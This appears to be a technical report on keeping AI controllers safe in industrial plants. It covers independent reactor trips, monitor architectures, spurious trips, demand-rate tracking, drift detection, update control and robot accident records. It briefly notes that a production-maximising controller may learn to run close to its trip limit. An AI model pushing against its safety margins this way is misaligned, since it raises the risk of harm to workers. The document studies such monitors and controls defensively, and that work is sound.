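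Giving the trip its own thermometer may not be enough if both thermometers are the same model. The beta factor is the share of failures that affect both devices. If it is 10 per cent, shared failures add 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ releases a year, and the total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is still too high. The reactor passes only if the beta factor is below about 6.4 per cent. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived beta factors from operating experience in the Norwegian petroleum industry. Their values were higher than those in many data sources, so designers have reason to be wary of a low figure from a handbook.

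For the reactor, independence comes down to these conditions:

1. The trip has its own sensor, preferably of a different type and in a different part of the vessel. Deposits that insulate one thermometer could otherwise insulate both.
2. The trip has its own logic. The 61508 Association (2023) notes that it is harder to demonstrate independence when control and safety programs run in the same controller.
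3. The trip has its own valve and water supply. If it acts through the controller's coolant valve, that valve can stick shut, overheat the reactor and disable the emergency cooling.
4. Neither the AI nor its update system can change the trip's settings, and a power or network failure makes the trip act.
5. Different technicians calibrate the two systems, or at least use different reference instruments.
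6. The trip is in service whenever demands are likely. If half of the demands come during start-up, when operators have bypassed the trip, the release frequency is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is 50 times the limit.
7. The trip's limit does not depend on the same unchecked equations that engineers used to train the controller. An error in the assumed heat of reaction could otherwise make the controller cool too little and the trip act too late.

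The same conditions apply to monitors and limiters. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a safety filter can repeat the AI's error if it receives the same corrupted camera stream or map. A barrier function that relies on a faulty thermometer would set the wrong limit even if its calculation were correct.

### Two ways to add AI to an existing plant

Winther and Fredriksen describe two architectures for plants that already have a conventional controller. Both keep that controller and add a monitor that determines, in every control cycle, whether the AI or the conventional controller runs the plant. The monitor checks the condition of the plant instead of the AI's commands. This gives the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment.

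In the architecture Winther and Fredriksen prefer, the plant has an independent safety function, such as the reactor's trip, in addition to the monitor and the old controller. They argue that the plant remains as safe as before, provided the company shows that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the trip. The monitor and old controller only prevent needless shutdowns, so the AI affects the plant's reliability rather than its safety.

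The reactor calculation shows that this is true only while the demand rate stays low. Suppose the valves, sensors and old controller cause 0.1 demands a year, and the AI would cause three more without a monitor. The reactor can tolerate about 0.23 demands a year, so the monitor and old controller must prevent about 96 per cent of the AI's failures from reaching the trip. The monitor therefore contributes to safety but needs only modest reliability, which engineers could demonstrate by testing it on 69 representative failures, provided it caught them all.

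The other architecture has no independent safety function, because safety was always part of the old control logic. The company then has to prove three claims:

- The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from wherever it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

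The second claim is harder to show than it looks, because the old controller earned its good record by running the plant continuously and correcting small deviations early. As a backup, it would take over only when the plant was already close to danger. In the example of the reactor without its trip, the AI fails three times a year, and the monitor and old controller together could fail to handle only one in 3,000 of those failures. Showing this would take about 9,000 successful trials. Winther and Fredriksen consider this architecture viable in many situations if the plant changes slowly enough for the switch to the old controller to work. An owner who can afford an independent trip should still install one.

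They also point out that both architectures treat the AI as a black box, so it could keep learning in use. TR 5469 allows this only at Level D. That restriction makes sense here because a changing AI can cause new kinds of failure, and the monitor's 69 successful trials involved only the old kinds. Without that evidence, the owner would need a trip good enough to handle almost continuous demands.

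### When an override is not enough

An override can help only if it can bring the plant to a safe state. Emergency cooling keeps a batch reactor safe only while the water lasts. If the tank holds enough water for two hours and the batch gives off heat for three, the override only delays a runaway reaction unless it also injects an inhibitor. A plant that is safe only under continuous control needs a verified backup controller that can run until people have ended the process. The probability that the backup fails during that time counts towards the risk.

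An override can work as designed and still act too late if it detects the danger late. In the robot cell, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres if the scanner and the arm need half a second to react. The scanner's boundary must therefore be at least that far outside the arm's reach. Slow plants leave more time to react, but a controller trained to maximise production may learn to run close to the trip limit, where small disturbances cause frequent demands on the override. Designers can restrict how close the controller gets, but this reduces production.

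Acting earlier causes more spurious trips, which lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, define as trips without any real process demand. If either of two trip channels can shut down the reactor, it gets about twice as many spurious trips as with one channel. With three channels, designers can require two to signal a trip before the reactor shuts down, which prevents most spurious trips while still tolerating one failed channel.

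Frequent spurious trips are dangerous mainly because operators may bypass the protection to avoid them. If operators disable the reactor's trip for one week a year, its average probability of failure rises from 0.0044 to about 0.024. At 0.1 demands a year, the release frequency rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the limit. A trip that operators leave switched on would be safer, even with a slightly higher failure rate.

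A monitor as complex as the AI brings back the original problem. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult to check without AI, so a monitor for a camera may itself need a neural network. They ask for AI-based checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. These measures help, but none proves independence. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* advises designers not to assume independence, and to base their estimate of correlated failures on experimental data where possible.

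Suppose two different networks each miss one in 1,000 entries to the robot cell. If their misses were independent, both would miss an entry once in a million entries. If the second network also misses a tenth of the entries that the first misses, both miss one entry in 10,000. Neither figure meets the cell's limit of one in ten million, and testing the pair to that limit takes as many entries as testing one network.

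Designers can often avoid a complex monitor by measuring something simpler than what the AI processes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that protection systems in nuclear plants limit pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow instead of sensing the core in detail. The robot cell's scanner works on the same principle.

A learned monitor is more acceptable if engineers can prove that it is correct. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a filter that uses a neural network to represent the set of safe states. The filter allows a command only if it would keep the plant in that set, and otherwise a backup takes over. The evidence that the filter is correct comes from verifying the network after training, so the network's complexity matters less. However, the filter relies on known equations for the plant, so it suits the reactor better than a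 camera.

The hardest failures to prevent are those that the override's designers never considered. If a learned planner swings the robot's arm faster than before, the gripper could throw a part out of the cell. The scanner would not react, because nobody would have crossed the boundary. A protective system can also introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which engineers must also analyse for the dangers it creates.

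In the reactor, the temperature trip protects against too little cooling, but the learned controller could also cool too much. If the vessel is too cold while the feed continues, the reaction slows and unreacted material builds up without activating the trip. When the vessel warms again, the material may react all at once and give off heat faster than the emergency cooling can remove it. The original hazard analysis may not mention this because the old controller may never have overcooled the vessel. Before installing the AI, engineers should repeat that analysis for every command the AI can give, including long sequences of commands, and identify the device that would stop each dangerous one. For this reactor, they would need a second trip that shuts off the feed when the temperature is too low.

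## Keeping the evidence valid during operation

The reactor's safety case assumes that the trip faces 0.1 demands a year, that it is tested yearly, and that the controller stays frozen. These assumptions can become false after start-up even if nobody modifies the trip.

Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a refinery heater with a trip for low fuel gas pressure. Its designers expected one demand in about 30 years and specified SIL 1. Budget cuts later reduced maintenance of a gas filter from quarterly to yearly. The filter clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Technicians had tested the trip on schedule throughout, so nobody noticed the problem until an auditor read the maintenance records. At one demand a year, the same calculation required SIL 3. A thirtyfold rise in demands calls for thirty times the risk reduction,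 which is a serious gap but smaller than the factor of a hundred given by Grone, who works for a supplier of safety systems.

| Change after start-up | Evidence it can invalidate | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| A more reactive raw material | The trip's temperature limit, which assumes a rise of at most 3 degrees a minute | Recalculate the rise and reset the trip |
| New lighting, camera or thermometer | Tests with the old pictures or readings | Run old and new side by side, then repeat the tests |
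| A retrained model or new supplier version | Tests, proofs and explanations of the old version | Assess it as a new model |
| A faster robot arm | The scanner's distance from the arm | Measure the stopping time again and move the boundary |
| Operators who accept advice by habit | The measured share of errors they catch | Repeat the simulator test |
| A trip that staff bypass or do not test | Its probability of failure on demand | Restore and test it before the next batch |

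The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 uses the term "data drift" for a change in the inputs. For example, a replacement sensor may have a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right answer changes even though the inputs may look the same. If the arm moves faster, a distance that used to be safe no longer is, and a monitor that checks only the distance readings will not detect the change.

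### Three demands in the first year

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which Grone quotes, requires plants to monitor the demand rate on each safety function, the causes of the demands, the actions taken, equipment failures and spurious trips. Suppose the reactor's log shows three demands in the first year. If demands arrive independently at 0.1 a year, the chance of three or more is:

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.00015, or about one in 6,500

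Either the assumed rate is wrong or the demands had a common cause, such as one sticking valve. In either case, the owner cannot keep using 0.1 a year. With three demands, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.8 to 7.8 a year. Even the lower figure is more than three times the reactor's maximum tolerable rate of 0.23 a year. At three demands a year, the earlier formula gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ releases a year, six times the limit.

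The owner should then take these steps:

1. Return the reactor to its conventional controller, or stop production if that controller may share the fault.
2. Check each event against the trip's own thermometer. A spurious trip is not a demand, and a single real demand in the year would be unremarkable, with a probability of about 10 per cent.
3. Find the cause of each real demand, and confirm that the trip and its valve worked correctly.
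4. Recalculate the risk with the observed rate, and apply the stricter hardware rule for functions with more than one demand a year.
5. Remove the cause or install a better trip before the learned controller returns.

Repairing the controller does not restore the original figure of 0.1. The reactor would have to run for 13 years without a demand to show from operation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the demand rate is below 0.23 a year. The owner therefore needs other evidence, such as simulator tests of the repaired controller in the conditions that caused the demands.

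The owner would have learned very little from a first year without any demands. The chance of such a year is 90 per cent if the true rate is 0.1 demands a year, but 37 per cent if the rate is one a year. Supporting the assumed rate of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 years without a demand, or one such year at each of 30 reactors with the same controller and similar batches.

exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that plants cannot validate a demand rate before operation, and that excess demands can push the accident rate almost tenfold over the tolerable limit. It recommends that designers assume no fewer than one demand in ten years. The reactor's case already meets this advice, so the advice would not have prevented the problem.

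Near misses give an earlier warning because they are more common. Suppose the engineers expect the vessel to pass 10 degrees above target once a year without reaching the trip limit. If that estimate were right, the probability of five or more such excursions in a year would be only about 0.4 per cent, so five would give the owner reason to investigate before the trip had to act.

### Keeping the trip tested and switched on

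*Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) notes that design assumptions sometimes conflict with the test intervals in a plant's maintenance system. It advises companies to give the people who operate the plant every design assumption, including demand rates, repair times and functions that nobody may override. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates this advice.

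For the reactor, testing the trip every two years instead of every year would raise the release frequency from 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, just below the limit of 10⁻⁵. Testing every three years would raise it above the limit. The test has to cover the thermometer, the logic and the valve, because testing the logic alone would not reveal a stuck valve.

The limit also determines how long operators may bypass the trip. At 0.1 demands a year, the trip's probability of failure on demand must stay below 0.01, and hidden faults account for 0.0044 of that. The remaining 0.0056 corresponds to about 49 hours of bypass a year, provided demands are no more likely during those hours than at other times. Operators should therefore log when each bypass starts and ends, and add up the hours.

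Test results can also show that the trip is less reliable than its designers assumed. At an assumed rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a yearly test has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure, so a failure in the first test is good reason to question that rate. Lundteigen and Kvam (2025) describe a cycle in which engineers count the failures found in tests, demands and normal operation, update the failure rate, check it against the required reliability and adjust the test interval. One trip produces too few failures to update its rate this way, so *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* groups comparable components, such as shutdown valves.

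### Detecting drift

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference and raises an alarm when they differ too much. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes one for 3D printing in a factory:

1. For each past observation, engineers calculate how the model's parameters would have to shift to fit it better.
2. They use some of these shifts to establish what is normal and the rest to set a control limit.
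3. They repeat the calculation for each new observation, and the detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds the limit.

The method needs the correct answer for every observation. Other detectors need only the inputs.

Owners should compare drift detectors by their false alarms, detection delays and missed changes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set time after the change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) averages the delay over detected changes only, so a detector that misses nine out of ten changes can still have a short average delay.

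Few published results give both detection delays and false-alarm rates from working plants. Industrial studies mostly report how well a detector separates faulty from normal operation. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, the detectors in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) had, on average, about a 77 per cent chance of giving a faulty stretch of data a higher score than a normal one. This average includes three faults that researchers consider undetectable. Most studies leave them out, which makes their results look better.

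Simulator results can also be misleading. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found that detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent did not carry over from a simulated process to a real plant. If the reactor's monitor made one check a minute, even that false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a week.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much drift lowers the scores of visual inspection models, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Artificial noise, blur and shadows reduced one model's score from 90.7 to 48.6. Real changes in lighting, camera angle and background lowered the three models' scores by only 1.6 to 3.7 points on average. Even these losses are too large for the robot cell, which has a limit of one missed entry in ten million.

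Studies outside industry show that drift detectors differ widely in how often they raise false alarms and miss real changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census income data for 30 simulated days without drift. The population stability index, which compares histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The robot cell has about 80 entries in an eight-hour shift, so this detector could raise a false alarm almost daily. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than half a day of false alarms and detected large changes on up to 90 per cent of days. Maximum mean discrepancy raised equally few false alarms but missed almost every change. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms, but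 the detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

*What Changed?* (2026) tested drift detectors on artificial data. EDDM, which TR 5469 suggests as a possible approach, raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting. Another method raised no false alarms but took 20 per cent longer to detect changes.

Monitoring only the inputs can miss a drop in a model's performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a study of mental-health data, a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. When the correct answers arrived a month late, a detector that tracked precision itself raised no alarm during the simulation, which lasted about a month.

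Industrial owners often have the correct answers much sooner. In the robot cell, the owner can keep comparing the camera's detections with the scanner's record of crossings. On the reactor, the thermometers show within minutes whether a predicted temperature was right. Such comparisons are better evidence than a change in the inputs, although *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that errors may rise only after the process has changed. A carpet factory, where yarn lots and dye batches keep changing, can use a simpler signal: how often the model flags a defect. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in that rate.

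The reference data for monitoring should stay fixed. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) favors adaptive limits because industrial data fluctuate too much for a constant threshold. But if deposits slowly build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, an adaptive limit may shift with the readings and fail to flag the buildup. The owner can use an adaptive limit to detect sudden changes and a second, fixed comparison with the data behind the safety case to detect gradual ones.

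### Limits that trigger a fallback

The owner should set the limits before start-up, when nobody is under pressure to keep a particular batch running. For the reactor they might be:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| One demand | Find the cause before the next batch |
| Two demands within a year | Return to the conventional controller and recalculate the risk |
| The trip fails a test or a real demand | Keep the reactor shut down until technicians have repaired and tested the trip |
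| 40 hours of bypass in a year | Allow no further bypass while a batch is running |
| Readings outside the tested range | Hand the batch over to the conventional controller |
| A drift alarm that a second batch confirms | Withdraw the model until engineers have tested it in the new conditions |

If the assumed rate of 0.1 demands a year is right, two or more demands occur in about one year in 200, so that rule rarely withdraws a good controller. But if the true rate is one a year, the rule has only a 26 per cent chance of being triggered in the first year, so the first demand also needs an investigation.

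Withdrawing an AI system's authorisation to act needs its own safe procedure. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises automation teams to define approved exit states for robots that lose this authorisation. For instance, an arm carrying a heavy part may need to put it down. The reactor's operators also need practice with the conventional controller, or the fallback will gradually become unreliable.

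### Retrained models and supplier updates

Some industrial models respond to drift by retraining themselves. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes one that predicts quality in a sintering plant, where heat fuses powdered ore into lumps. After each retraining, the model adopts the current data as its new reference. The 3D-printing framework pauses its monitoring when an alarm sounds and starts adjusting the model. Such updates may improve product quality, but in a safety role they would replace the tested model with an untested one when conditions are least familiar.

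TR 5469 describes software updates as a significant undertaking in functional safety and wants developers to plan for them from the earliest design stages. They need to know when an update is safe to install and how to detect one that has failed. An owner can handle a new version as follows:

1. Block automatic updates, and require the supplier to disclose every change to the model, its training data and the software around it.
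2. Run both versions on recorded inputs, including all known misses and near misses, and examine every disagreement.
3. Repeat the tests, proofs and explanation checks that the safety case relies on.
4. Review whether the new version could change the number or type of demands on the trip.
5. Install it while the equipment is in its safe state, and check that the installed file is identical to the tested one.
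6. Keep the old version ready to restore, and record which version made each decision.

An update that the supplier describes as minor still needs the tests, because a change in how the camera software crops or brightens a picture can alter the network's output even when the network itself is unchanged.

### Injuries on record

Few injuries from AI-controlled or AI-guarded industrial equipment have been documented, and the available accounts lack detail. *Assessing the risks of applying artificial intelligence to occupational safety* (Berezutskyi, 2025) describes a food plant where an AI inspected packages and coordinated robot arms. During maintenance, a worker entered the arms' working area without stopping the line. The system did not detect the worker, who suffered a hand injury. Berezutskyi blames the AI's failure to recognise people and its lack of a connection to the emergency stop.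 He does not identify the plant, date or investigator and cites no log, so the account does not establish the cause.

Reports of better-documented robot accidents do not mention AI. 설 (2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, on the news site iNews24, that a South Korean food worker died in September after palletising equipment restarted while he was still inside. The equipment had been stopped to deal with a fault and workers had been told to leave, but nobody noticed that he had stayed. Police and the labour ministry were still investigating.

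Three other cases come from records of the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The Machine Record covers a 2018 death in *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 2019 injury in *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* and a 2017 injury in *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*.

| Accident | Was AI shown to be a cause? | Record of the cause | Independent protection |
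|---|---|---|---|
| Food packaging line, undated | No, only alleged | No log cited | The emergency stop had no link to the AI |
| South Korea, 2026 | No AI reported | Investigation under way | None reported |
| United States, 2018: the worker entered a robot's area during a test run | No AI mentioned | Short official narrative | None mentioned |
| United States, 2019: the worker was fixing a laser inside a machine | No AI mentioned | Short official narrative | An interlocked door, which the worker closed behind him |
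| United States, 2017: a robot moved while a worker adjusted guide rails | No AI mentioned | Short official narrative | None mentioned |

These records cannot show that AI is safe, or that it is more dangerous than conventional equipment. Nobody publishes how many hours such systems run, so an accident rate cannot be calculated, and a narrative of a few sentences may not mention the software. But in all five cases the worker was already within the machine's reach, which shows a weakness in conventional guarding and strengthens the case for a camera that can block a restart.

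### Finding the cause afterwards

TR 5469 recommends recording field data for incident response and using reported incidents to extend the tests. Suppose the restart camera in the robot cell fails to protect someone. Investigators can replay the recorded frames through the same version of the network and compare the result with the log:

| Replay | Log | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
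| No person detected | No stop command | The network, or a picture too poor to use |
| Person detected | No stop command | The software around the network, or frames that arrived late |
| Person detected | Stop command sent, but the arm moved | The relay or wiring |
| Frames missing or frozen | Any | The camera or the recorder |

This works only if the cell saved the frames from before and after the event, the model version, the commands, the arm's position and any bypass, all timestamped by the same clock. The recorder should be separate from the AI's computer, so that a single crash cannot both stop the arm's protection and erase the evidence.

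If the network was at fault, investigators can use altered pictures and other explanation methods to find out what it missed. The owner should then restrict every cell that runs the same version. If developers add the recorded frames to the training data, the owner has to test the retrained network on new entries staged with different people in similar positions.
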